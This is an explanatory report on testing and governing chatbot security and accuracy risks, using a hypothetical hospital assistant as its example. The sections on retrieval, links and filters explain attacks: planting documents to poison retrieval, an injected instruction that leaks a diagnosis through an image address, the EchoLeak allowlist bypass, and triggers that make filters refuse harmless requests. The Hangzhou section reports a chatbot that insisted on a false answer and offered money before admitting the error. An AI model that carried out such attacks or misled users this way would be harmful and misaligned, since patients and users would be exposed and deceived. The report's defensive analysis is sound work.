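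Even a test in which every attack fails leaves some doubt. Under the statistical rule of three, if all *n* attacks fail, we can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. If all 2,000 injections fail, the success rate could still be as high as 0.15 percent, which would give an attacker with 1,000 attempts a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, so the hospital can't use it to estimate the risk from a method invented later.

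### Looking for a way in

Security testers usually begin with threat modelling, which means listing who might attack, what they might want, and every route they could take to it. At the hospital, the targets include the chat logs, the patient records and the appointment book, and the routes include the login page, referral letters and the software packages the assistant depends on.

In a penetration test, the hospital then pays people to break into its systems. They follow whatever looks promising, so two good teams may find different flaws. For attacks on the model, testers can also run thousands of prompts automatically and calculate how often the attacks succeed. Once engineers fix a flaw, the testers repeat the attack and try variations on it.

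China's first public test of live AI products, in 2025, covered 15 products from 10 companies. The testers found 281 flaws, of which 177 (63 percent) were specific to large models. The main types were improper output, information leaks, prompt injection, unlimited consumption of computing power and traditional software flaws.

The average is about 19 flaws per product, but it is hard to judge whether that is a lot, because the count depends on how many people look, how long they look, and whether they record ten versions of one injection as one flaw or ten. The count also leaves out the number of attempts, so it can't show what share of attacks succeeded. It is better evidence that products already in use had both old and new kinds of flaws. The other 104 flaws were not specific to large models, which fits the DeepSeek case, where researchers got into a database without attacking the model.

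"Improper output" is an odd item on a list of security flaws because it concerns what a model says, but testers can look for it as they would other security flaws, by searching for one input that makes a chatbot produce forbidden text. Content failures can therefore be tested for the worst case as well as the average case.

### A pass mark for content

The clearest example of an average test is in the Standardization Administration of China's chatbot standard, GB/T 45654-2025. It lists 31 risks: eight types of content that violate "core socialist values", nine types of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two failures, grossly inaccurate answers and unhelpful ones, that matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical information.

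An appendix suggests how to test for them. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000 at random and check the model's answers by hand. They also use software to check the answers to at least 1,000 questions. In each check, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. With 1,000 questions and a score near 90 percent, the margin of error is about ±1.9 points, so a model that scores 91 percent may have a true rate just below 90 percent.

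A larger problem is that the pass mark applies to all the risks together. The question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each type of political or discriminatory content, but only 20 on each of the other 14 types. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 20 on gross inaccuracy, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. The hospital's assistant could get all ten wrong and lose only one percentage point.

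A model could score perfectly on this test by refusing every question, so the standard also tests refusals. Assessors ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health.

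The security clauses have no comparable test. Assessors check for backdoors by looking for a detection plan and a record that the provider carried it out. They check the defences against injection attacks and data theft by reading the monitoring plans and logs. They also confirm that the provider keeps its training systems separate from those that answer users. None of these suggested checks includes an attempt to break in, so a provider with orderly records and weak defences might pass.

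General accuracy is tested in a similar way. The standard requires providers to reduce errors, but assessors check only that providers have technical measures to do this. An ordinary chatbot that invents book titles could satisfy this clause without anyone measuring how often it invents them.

### Sampling the training data

The same standard judges training data by averages. Before collecting from a source, a provider must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content in the first 29 risk types. The provider checks again after collection. Later, assessors examine at least 4,000 filtered items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must be clean.

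These checks suit a problem like hate speech, where less is better and a little may do limited harm, but they are badly suited to poisoning. In Anthropic's experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model tested. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among 100 million, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 1 percent chance of including one, and finding it would lower the score by 0.025 percentage points. The software check would cover about 25 of the poisoned documents, but it would flag them only if they matched its keywords or triggered its classifiers.

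A companion draft national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), covers only training data. It names leaks, theft and poisoning as risks, and lists 29 categories of harmful content in an appendix. It requires providers to encrypt and back up the data, control who can access it, and record where each item came from.

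Under the draft, assessors inspect the provider's logs, design documents and equipment, and compare samples of the data with the recorded web addresses. These checks would help an investigator trace a poisoned document after somebody had noticed the damage, but they would do less to reveal the poisoning, because a poisoned page can have an accurate address. The final standard, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the draft's stages of collection, pre-processing and use.

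### The same models under different tests

CAICT, a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, grades models by risk instead of setting one pass mark. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes results from July 2025 for 15 models that write code: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

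A grade is more informative than a pass, but CAICT leaves most of the results anonymous, so a hospital choosing a model, for example, can't tell which two to avoid. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July and promised certificates. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to register, so the published grades may make the industry look safer than it is.

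Two other CAICT findings show how much test results depend on what testers examine. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 and found sensitive material in 6 percent of the model's reasoning. A test that marked only final answers would have missed this. CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 percent, or tripled, when testers tried to provoke it. ChinAI's account gives no starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1 to 3 percent or from 20 to 60 percent.

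*M3-SafetyBench* reports how often each model gives unsafe answers to plain questions and to jailbreaks. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (杨, 程) tested 19 Chinese models on more than 170,000 prompts. Some were plain questions, and others were rewritten as jailbreaks with role-play, an imposed writing style, a set opening or fake citations. Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 4.6 percent of the plain open-ended questions and 16 percent of the jailbreaks. The comparison is only rough because the two sets of questions don't cover the same topics, which is probably why one small model did slightly better on the jailbreaks.

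Yang and colleagues also tested what they call functional security, which covers stored data, the model's code and weights, and the surrounding hardware and software. An automatic judge marked the open-ended answers in the content test because there were too many for people to read. Human experts reviewed the smaller number of suspected vulnerabilities from the functional security test and scored each one by how much of the system it affected and how much damage it could do.

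Four models appear in both sets of published results:

| Model | Content score (higher is safer) | Functional risk score (lower is safer) | Where the flaw was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 91.70 | 4.8 | Data security |
| Baichuan2-13B | 86.39 | 3 | Model security |
| GLM-4-9B | 84.20 | 2 | System security |
| Baichuan2-7B | 82.91 | 3 | Model security |

Qwen2-7B had the safest answers of the four and the most serious functional flaw. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the flaws are in different parts of the systems. But the table shows that a buyer can't use a content score in place of a security test.

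Yang and colleagues also scored content generously, counting answers as safe when the judge called them disputed. In the overall score, political topics have a weight of 0.5, personal safety 0.3 and general topics 0.2, so a hospital would want to see the medical results separately.

These difficulties support a remark in CAICT's report on AI safety governance (2026) that AI is harder to test than traditional networks and data. A tester can confirm that a database requires a password, but deciding whether 170,000 answers are safe takes a judge that also makes mistakes.

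### Scoring how bad a failure is

Success rates and error rates give every failure equal weight. If the assistant recommends a lethal dose, that counts as one error, the same as giving the wrong visiting hours. Jia and colleagues try to correct this by also scoring severity.

The 523 collected cases date from 2021 to 2024. In 255, the model failed without outside malice, and in 268 somebody deliberately caused the failure. The accidental failures fall into four categories: fabrication, bias, unclear limits to the model's abilities, and leaks of private information. The deliberate ones fall into five: poisoned training, inputs crafted to mislead the model, manipulated prompts, abuse of the service, and theft of information.

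The cases come from research papers, incident databases and technical reports, so the nearly even split between accidents and attacks partly reflects what people chose to study and publish, and doesn't show that the two are equally common. Six language models first described each case, and human experts reviewed only the cases on which the models disagreed. In a trial on 100 cases, this raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.74 to 0.89, but models can agree by making the same mistake.

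To grade a risk, Jia and colleagues adapt DREAD, a scoring method from software security. It gives up to nine points each for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. They combine the points into two scores:

Impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users

Likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

A grid then combines the two scores into a rating of low, medium or high risk. In their worked example, which resembles the hospital's problem, researchers had asked a chatbot built into a search engine ten questions about each of 50 commonly prescribed drugs. Of the 500 answers, 54 percent agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22 percent could lead to serious harm or death.

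Jia and colleagues give this case 9 for damage and 9 for affected users, so its impact is 9. They give it 7 for reproducibility, because the errors appeared across many drugs, and 8 for exploitability, because any patient can trigger an error by asking an ordinary question. They also give it 6 for discoverability. The likelihood is therefore 2.8 + 3.2 + 1.2 = 7.2, and the case rates as high risk even though it involved no attack.

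The scheme lets a hospital compare the risk of a wrong dose with that of a stolen file, which neither a success rate nor an error rate can do. But its discoverability score suits attacks better than errors. A flaw that is easy to find makes an attack more dangerous because more attackers will find it. Jia and colleagues point out that a wrong dose is more dangerous when it is hard to spot, but lowering discoverability from 6 to 1 in their formula would reduce the likelihood from 7.2 to 6.2, making a better-hidden error look less risky. The hospital could fix this by reversing the discoverability score when there is no attacker.

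### What practitioners fear and what the incidents show

All these tests depend on someone deciding what to look for. OWASP, the software security foundation, has long relied on practitioners to decide which risks matter most in applications built on language models. For its 2026 list, published in August, it also compared their votes with a record of what had gone wrong (OWASP, 2026).

Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that his team had collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The team built classifiers to read them, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The votes counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because OWASP's project leaders didn't want one unrepresentative year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

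The table shows four of the ten entries, as described in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). "Excessive agency" means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. "Misinformation" means any false or unsupported output that looks credible enough to act on, including fabrications.

| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Votes compared with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
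| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Votes and incidents agree |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Votes and incidents largely agree |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom in the vote, near the top on incidents |

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injections to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the argument that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If this explanation is right, the low count is a poor measure of the danger to a system without such defences.

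OWASP argues that as models increasingly operate other software, misinformation leads to wrong actions more often than practitioners realize. Mend.io, a security company, offers a simpler explanation in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, suggesting that people whose job is to stop attackers think mainly about attackers, though many failures don't involve one.

Mend.io's explanation is plausible, given who voted. It also claims that failures without an attacker are the most expensive, but the evidence is a count of incidents, which doesn't measure their cost.

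### Is it really a defence effect?

Defences probably explain part of the gap. In the contest Dziemian and colleagues describe, most attempts failed, but attackers eventually succeeded against every model. A low success rate per attempt would keep incidents rare only if attackers made few attempts.

The choice of databases is another possible explanation. A public vulnerability database usually lists flaws in particular products so that customers know what to update. If somebody hijacks an assistant the hospital built for itself, there may be no product to list. These databases also include flaws that researchers found before any criminal did, so some of the 7,714 "incidents" may have had no victim.

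Some incidents are also hard to classify. EchoLeak began as a prompt injection and would have ended in the disclosure of sensitive information, so a classifier could reasonably choose either category. If OWASP's classifiers tended to classify incidents by result rather than method, they would have counted such injections as disclosures, a category that ranks high on incidents. The 1,075 incidents without enough detail could also include injections, because a company that announces only that "data was accessed" leaves out the detail needed to recognise one.

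Who reports a failure may matter more than either of these. A successful injection can be invisible to the victim, and a company that discovers one has reasons to keep quiet. Google's reward scheme excludes prompt injections, so outsiders have less reason to report them to Google. Misinformation is often reported by people with no reason to hide it. Judges publish the invented cases they find, and Charlotin's database alone holds more than 2,300 filings. If OWASP's sources included a collection that large, it could by itself change the ranking of 6,639 incidents.

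Attackers may also have easier options. Some visitors to the decoy servers used standard hacking methods, and someone who can get into an unprotected database doesn't need prompt injection. In that case, prompt injection would be rare for now but could become common as companies close the easier routes.

OWASP's explanation is hard to disprove with its own data. A large number of injections would have shown that the risk was high, and OWASP takes a small number as a sign that defences are working. Companies' private logs of attempts would settle the question better. If they showed many attempts and few successes, OWASP would be right. Few attempts would suggest that attackers were not interested, and many successes that never became public would suggest a reporting problem.

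China's test of live products gives some support to the reporting explanation, because testers who looked for prompt injection flaws found them, but it doesn't show how often criminals exploit them. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. The votes are still worth keeping because practitioners may know about private incidents that no database contains.

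Counting incidents ignores severity, just as counting does in the tests. Suppose the hospital's assistant gives 60 patients a harmless wrong answer and a single injection exposes 50,000 records. Misinformation is then 60 times as common, but the injection affects more than 800 times as many people. If one of the 60 answers recommended a fatal dose, however, the misinformation could easily be more serious. A severity score like the one Jia and colleagues propose would make the record more useful, provided the reports contained enough detail to calculate it.

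The thousands of sorted incidents in OWASP's data are fairly good evidence that false output causes trouble more often than security practitioners had assumed. The surprisingly small number of recorded injections is much weaker evidence that injections are rare, because so many could have gone unrecorded.

Commercial interests also affect the discussion. Invicti, Mend.io and ReversingLabs sell security products, and OWASP (2026) announced four new industry sponsors along with its list, so they all have a reason to emphasise attacks. The high ranking of misinformation is more credible because it runs against that interest.

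### Testing what happens after a failure

OWASP's record suggests that the hospital should test more than individual questions and answers. An assistant might answer 98 percent of dose questions correctly and still do serious damage if it acts on the other 2 percent. Testers could remove a patient's June blood test from a copy of the system, ask the assistant to review her medicines, and see whether it flags the missing result or uses May's instead. They would count both the wrong changes the assistant proposes and those that reach the record after the clinician's check.

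For prompt injection, the hospital can test what a hijacked model could do, rather than whether the model resists. Testers replace the model with a simple program that has the same permissions and tries every harmful action, such as opening other patients' files, sending them to an outside address or deleting appointments. ReversingLabs quotes Dave Hayes, a vice president at the software company FusionAuth, as saying that permissions can be deterministic even though a model's behaviour is probabilistic. If the system blocks an action for the test program, it should also block it for a hijacked model, however the attacker words the injection.

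Penetration tests and accuracy reviews can both easily miss a leak in which the model shows one patient another patient's record. A penetration tester looks for ways an attacker could get in, but this leak needs no attacker. A pharmacist checking answers for accuracy would find no error in the other patient's blood test, because the result is genuine. To catch the leak, the hospital could create two fictitious patients, ask 10,000 ordinary questions as one of them, and search the answers for details that belong to the other.

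If the search finds none, the rule of three puts the leak rate below about 0.03 percent. With 10,000 conversations a day, that still allows as many as three daily leaks. The hospital would learn more by testing the access check. Without involving the model, testers can log in as each type of user and request files that user isn't allowed to see. The check should refuse every request, and testers should repeat the test whenever the software or permissions change.

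## Do defences against one kind help or harm the other?

The access check protects patients' records without making the assistant's answers worse. Few other defences reduce one kind of risk without increasing the other. Retrieval, for example, makes the assistant less likely to invent doses, but it also gives attackers a collection of documents to tamper with or steal.

### Retrieval and the documents behind it

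In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested how many planted documents it takes to control an answer. They picked a set of questions, chose a false answer to each, and added five short texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 documents. The system then gave the chosen false answer to 97 percent of the questions. The simulated attacker couldn't see the store, the search software or the model.

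The genuine documents offered little protection, because an attacker only has to outrank the few that would otherwise top the search results. Each planted text had two parts. One resembled the question closely enough for the search software to select it, and the other led the model to the false answer. In the hospital's store, the first part might be "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?" and the second might be a made-up bulletin announcing a higher limit.

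Such a text contains no command, so a filter for prompt injections could easily miss it. Zou and colleagues also tried paraphrasing and a check for unnatural wording, but neither was enough to stop the attack.

Later work suggests that the 97 percent reflects conditions that favour the attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that *PoisonedRAG* works only if the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that give the correct answer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares 13 attacks and finds them much less effective on expanded versions of the usual test datasets. Real systems also split long documents into chunks before storing them, which can separate the two parts of a planted text. *Confundo* (2026) reports that this splitting defeats earlier attacks, but also presents a new attack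 designed to survive it.

None of the seven defences covered by the same benchmark gives robust protection. Filters that remove suspicious documents also remove good ones. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports results for several variants of a filter called RAGuard. One missed 10.7 percent of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of the clean ones. Another missed only 5.5 percent but wrongly flagged 14.3 percent. If the filter removes the genuine page about a drug, the model may go back to guessing the dose, which retrieval was meant to prevent.

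The store can also leak. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks on fourteen models and found that making answers more faithful to the retrieved documents can increase leakage. The hospital wants the assistant to copy the drug list exactly, but a model that does this will probably also copy another patient's letter if the search software supplies it.

The same experiments suggest a way around the conflict. Total leakage was roughly the share of the store that the attacker's questions retrieved multiplied by the share of the retrieved text that the attacker's instructions got the model to repeat. If those shares were 60 and 50 percent, the attacker would get about 30 percent of the store. Cutting the first to 6 percent would reduce the leak to about 3 percent without making the model less faithful. The hospital should therefore restrict the search and still let the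 model quote the results.

Weaker restrictions help less. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automated attack on a store of medical conversations. Mixing in public documents only lowered one measure of the amount extracted from 44.2 to 33.5 percent. Returning only documents that closely match the question blocked more of the attack, but a patient who words a question unusually might then get no documents.

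### Links and images

Links help defend against fabrication because a patient can catch some false answers by opening the source. But a link or image in an answer includes a web address, which can carry data.

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a referral letter, telling the assistant to end its answer with an image from the attacker's website and to add the patient's diagnosis to the image's address. The patient's browser requests the image as soon as it displays the answer. The attacker's server records the address, including the diagnosis, and sends back a transparent dot that the patient never notices. An ordinary link is safer because the browser sends no data until somebody clicks it, but an attacker can encourage a click by labelling the link "Read the full leaflet".

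The hospital could allow images to load only from approved addresses. Microsoft had such a restriction, but EchoLeak got past it through an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch images from other sites. An approved address is therefore safe only if it doesn't forward requests.

Removing every link would close this route but leave patients unable to check anything. It is better to have the model give only the number of the document it used and let ordinary software look up the link in the hospital's own list. An attacker who plants an instruction then can't choose the address, but patients lose links to anything outside the hospital's collection, such as a new guideline on a government website.

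### Stored conversations and the 2025 court order

Providers need records of conversations to spot repeated jailbreak attempts and trace the causes of wrong answers. Intruders could have taken the same kind of records from DeepSeek's exposed database. Deleting records sooner limits how much intruders can take, but a court can order a provider to keep them, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build AI models, and the news organisations in the case wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make the company preserve everything. But on 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she ordered OpenAI to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user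 had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. She noted that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would set the deleted material aside without an order.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) calls the demand an overreach. It says the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. Business customers using a "zero data retention" service were also unaffected, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers.

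OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

OpenAI's general duty to save newly deleted chats ended by agreement on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had named. In October OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the saved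 data, and that it was not handing the data over at that time.

OpenAI lost a separate dispute over logs it kept in the ordinary course of business. It had offered to search a sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He accepted that the sample size, the removal of identities and a protective order were enough to protect users (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026).

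In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). By July the newspapers were asking for penalties, accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence. OpenAI called the allegations false and said it was defending users' privacy (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). In early November the two sides were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

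The hospital therefore can't honestly promise patients that their conversations will be gone after 30 days. It can promise to delete them unless a court or the law requires it to keep them. Only conversations that nobody stored were completely inaccessible.

### Filters triggered on purpose

An attacker who can't steal anything may still be able to make a safety filter block honest users. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) tested this in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* on Llama Guard, Meta's family of filter models, and on chat models trained to refuse harmful requests.

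The researchers started with harmless questions on general knowledge, programming, mathematics and logic. A program searched for a short text that would make the safeguard reject almost any question containing it. It began with a plainly harmful sentence and repeatedly changed or deleted words, keeping versions that still set off the safeguard but looked less suspicious. One example is "buffs bombkup deton it". In some tests the attacker could inspect the safeguard's weights, and in others the attacker could only send it queries. They also tried poisoning the model through fine-tuning, using 20 examples that trained it to refuse whenever an innocent-looking trigger sentence appeared.

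| Attack | Target | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Added text, with access to the weights | Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% |
| Added text, queries only | Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% |
| Added text, queries only | GPT-3.5 | 52.7% |
| Added text, queries only | GPT-4o | 15.5% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning with a trigger | GPT-3.5 | 77.8% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning with a trigger | GPT-4o | 12.5% |

The rates for added text apply when the text is at the end of the request. When it was placed at a random position, the rate for Llama Guard 3 fell from 98.8 to 83.5 percent. Short questions were the easiest to block, which is a problem for a hospital whose patients mostly type a sentence or two. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o resisted better because it reasons step by step, but they didn't test this, and GPT-4o isn't usually considered a reasoning model.

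To add text to someone else's requests, an attacker must first break into the victim's software or trick the victim into using a doctored prompt template. Anyone with that access could do worse things, though a string of refusals may attract less attention than a crash. Planting the text in a referral letter might be easier if the filter also scans retrieved documents, but the study didn't cover this.

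Two existing defences against manipulated prompts reduced the blocking caused by the attack, but did more harm than the attack itself. With these defences in place, the filter caught fewer than 30 percent of harmful requests and rejected more than 10 percent of harmless ones, even when nobody was attacking. A hospital would do better to watch for a sudden rise in refusals and have a person review the blocked questions.

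### Privacy training and rare facts

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one record, and a rare fact may appear in only one. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on accuracy in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, had it write articles on some of the same topics, and calculated the share of its claims that the original articles supported.

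On AI topics too recent to be in GPT-J's original training data, the fine-tuned model scored 37.7 percent without privacy protection, 33.8 percent with an ε of 16 and 31.6 percent with a stricter ε of 8. The original model, which had not been trained on the articles, scored 32.9 percent, so fine-tuning with the stricter setting brought no measurable benefit. The drop from 37.7 to 33.8 percent at ε = 16 was too small to rule out chance. The private models kept what GPT-J had learned before fine-tuning.

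VaultGemma, which had privacy protection from the start, scored 39.5 percent on science articles, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3. Neither this comparison nor the others isolates the effect of privacy protection. Gemma 3 was trained on different data. Gemma 2, which scored 50.3 percent, shares VaultGemma's data but is twice VaultGemma's size.

The researchers also taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, over 15 passes through the data. Without privacy noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, it learned none at any frequency tested. These thresholds can't apply to every model, because VaultGemma has an ε of 2 and still answers some general knowledge questions.

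These results were measured, but the explanation for them is partly inferred. Privacy noise made the models spread their probability over more possible next words, and in a much simpler word-pair model, more noise led to more false statements. Ramesh and colleagues infer that the same spreading causes language models to state falsehoods. They didn't test training a private model to say "I don't know", which might lead it to give harmless non-answers about some of the lost facts instead of false ones.

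For the hospital, the conflict matters less than it seems, because the assistant looks up patients' results instead of memorising them.

### Controls that serve both kinds

Some controls reduce security and content risks together, mostly because they don't depend on knowing whether a failure was an attack or a mistake.

The hospital can record who supplied each document, who approved it and when. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who publishes a page that repeats the terms of a scientific question and adds misleading text. A store that accepts only approved documents would keep out such a page, whether it was malicious or merely wrong. A pharmacist could also use the record to check where a dose came from. The record has to cover deletions too. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, cites a demonstration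 in which Microsoft's Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

Narrow permissions help against both kinds of risk. The access check stops accidental leaks as well as thefts. Limits on what the assistant can change work the same way. If it can't change prescriptions, it can't alter one because of a planted instruction or a dose it invented.

Requiring human approval for consequential actions can let a clinician, for example, catch a wrong dose whatever caused it, provided she has few enough requests to read each one properly.

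A hospital can delete the full text of conversations after a short time and keep an audit log that links each answer to the documents behind it. The log helps investigators trace both poisoned pages and unintentional errors, but it still needs protection, because a record that someone's answer drew on a page about HIV drugs reveals a lot about that person.

### A set of controls for the hospital

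The hospital's assistant answers questions, books appointments and handles medical records, so it needs only a short list of abilities. These choices suit it, and each has a price:

| Choice | What the hospital gives up |
|---|---|
| The assistant searches only the patient's own file and pages that a pharmacist has approved | New guidance is unavailable until a pharmacist has read it |
| Doses come only from the drug list or the current prescription, never from an outside letter | The assistant can't explain a dose that a specialist has only just proposed |
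| Software builds links from document numbers, and answers load no outside images | Patients can't follow a link to an outside source |
| A clinician approves every change to medicines and every record sent outside the hospital | Changes take longer, and 50 a day at two minutes each would use 100 minutes of clinicians' time |
| Questions that the filter blocks go to a nurse | Nurses spend time on false alarms, and patients lose some privacy |
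| The supplier stores no conversations, and the hospital deletes its own copies after 30 days | The supplier can't investigate faults from its own records, and the hospital can't reread older chats |
| The hospital doesn't fine-tune the model on patients' letters | The model doesn't learn the staff's abbreviations and habits of wording |

The 30-day limit is the hardest of these to defend. A patient who took a wrong dose in March may not connect it with her illness until June, after the conversation has been deleted. The hospital could copy any answer about a dose into her medical record, which it already protects and keeps for years. That would preserve evidence from the few conversations most likely to cause serious harm, but it would also let everyone who treats her see more of what she told the assistant.

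## Who must deal with each kind under laws, standards and reporting schemes?

A hospital that uses a chatbot can choose how long to keep its chats, but the law determines who is responsible if a log is stolen or the model invents a dose. Leaked records mostly fall under cybersecurity and data protection laws, many of which are older than chatbots. Rules on what a model generates are newer, and they are much stricter about unlawful content than about ordinary mistakes.

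### China's security laws and content rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and AI, so it oversees both kinds of risk. According to Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect*, the core security laws are the Cybersecurity Law, adopted in 2016, and the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both in force since 2021. The Personal Information Protection Law requires an organisation to act when personal information leaks, whether or not an attack caused the leak. A Chinese hospital would therefore have to deal with the misdirected record as well as the copied logs.

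China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, raised the maximum fines, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). For an ordinary network operator whose failure has grave consequences, such as a large-scale data leak, the maximum rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million (about $286,000). For operators of critical infrastructure, it rose from 1 million yuan to 10 million in the worst cases.

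The amendment also added an article on AI, but it gives chatbot companies no specific duties. The article mainly commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and to encouraging the use of AI in cybersecurity. According to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025), the official purpose is to support research while reducing emerging risks. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* reports that some legislators, local governments and members of the public had asked for the law to respond to AI's rapid development.

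The main rules on content are China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. They make providers of services offered to the public responsible for unlawful output and require them to protect what users type. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. Since September 2025, separate rules have required visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in its files.

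Sheehan and Singer, by contrast, see control of political content as the main driver, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The assessment requirement fits their reading well, because it depends on a service's influence on public opinion, not on how much personal data it holds. Their reading explains the Cybersecurity Law less well, because that law's higher fines also apply to leaks and damaged infrastructure.

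### The Hangzhou ruling on fabricated output

The Hangzhou Internet Court has decided China's first lawsuit over a fabricated AI answer. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) describes how a chatbot gave a user false information about a university campus when he asked about applying there in June 2025. When he objected, it repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It admitted the error only after he supplied the university's admissions information. It then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, and he did so, seeking 9,999 yuan.

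The court dismissed the claim. It held that the offer of money didn't bind the company, because an AI isn't a legal person and nothing showed the company had intended to make the offer. It also found that users couldn't reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.

The more important question was whether the chatbot was a product or a service, because a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The court decided it was a service, so the user had to show that the company was at fault. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no fixed purpose or workable quality test, that its answers aren't normally highly dangerous, and that the provider can't fully foresee or control them. It also thought stricter liability might hold back the industry.

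The judges then set out three duties, which are much stricter for unlawful content than for mistakes:

- **Unlawful content:** the provider has a strict duty to check for material that the law forbids.
- **Warnings:** the provider must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and warn them directly when an important interest is at stake.
- **Accuracy:** the provider must use the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy, such as retrieval, but needn't guarantee that every answer is right.

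The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and on the chat screen, and it used retrieval. The user also had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or that the false answer had affected his decision.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, interprets the first duty as an obligation of result, meaning that a provider is at fault as soon as its model generates unlawful content. That would be far stricter than China's chatbot standard, which a service can pass even if up to 10 percent of its sampled answers fail.

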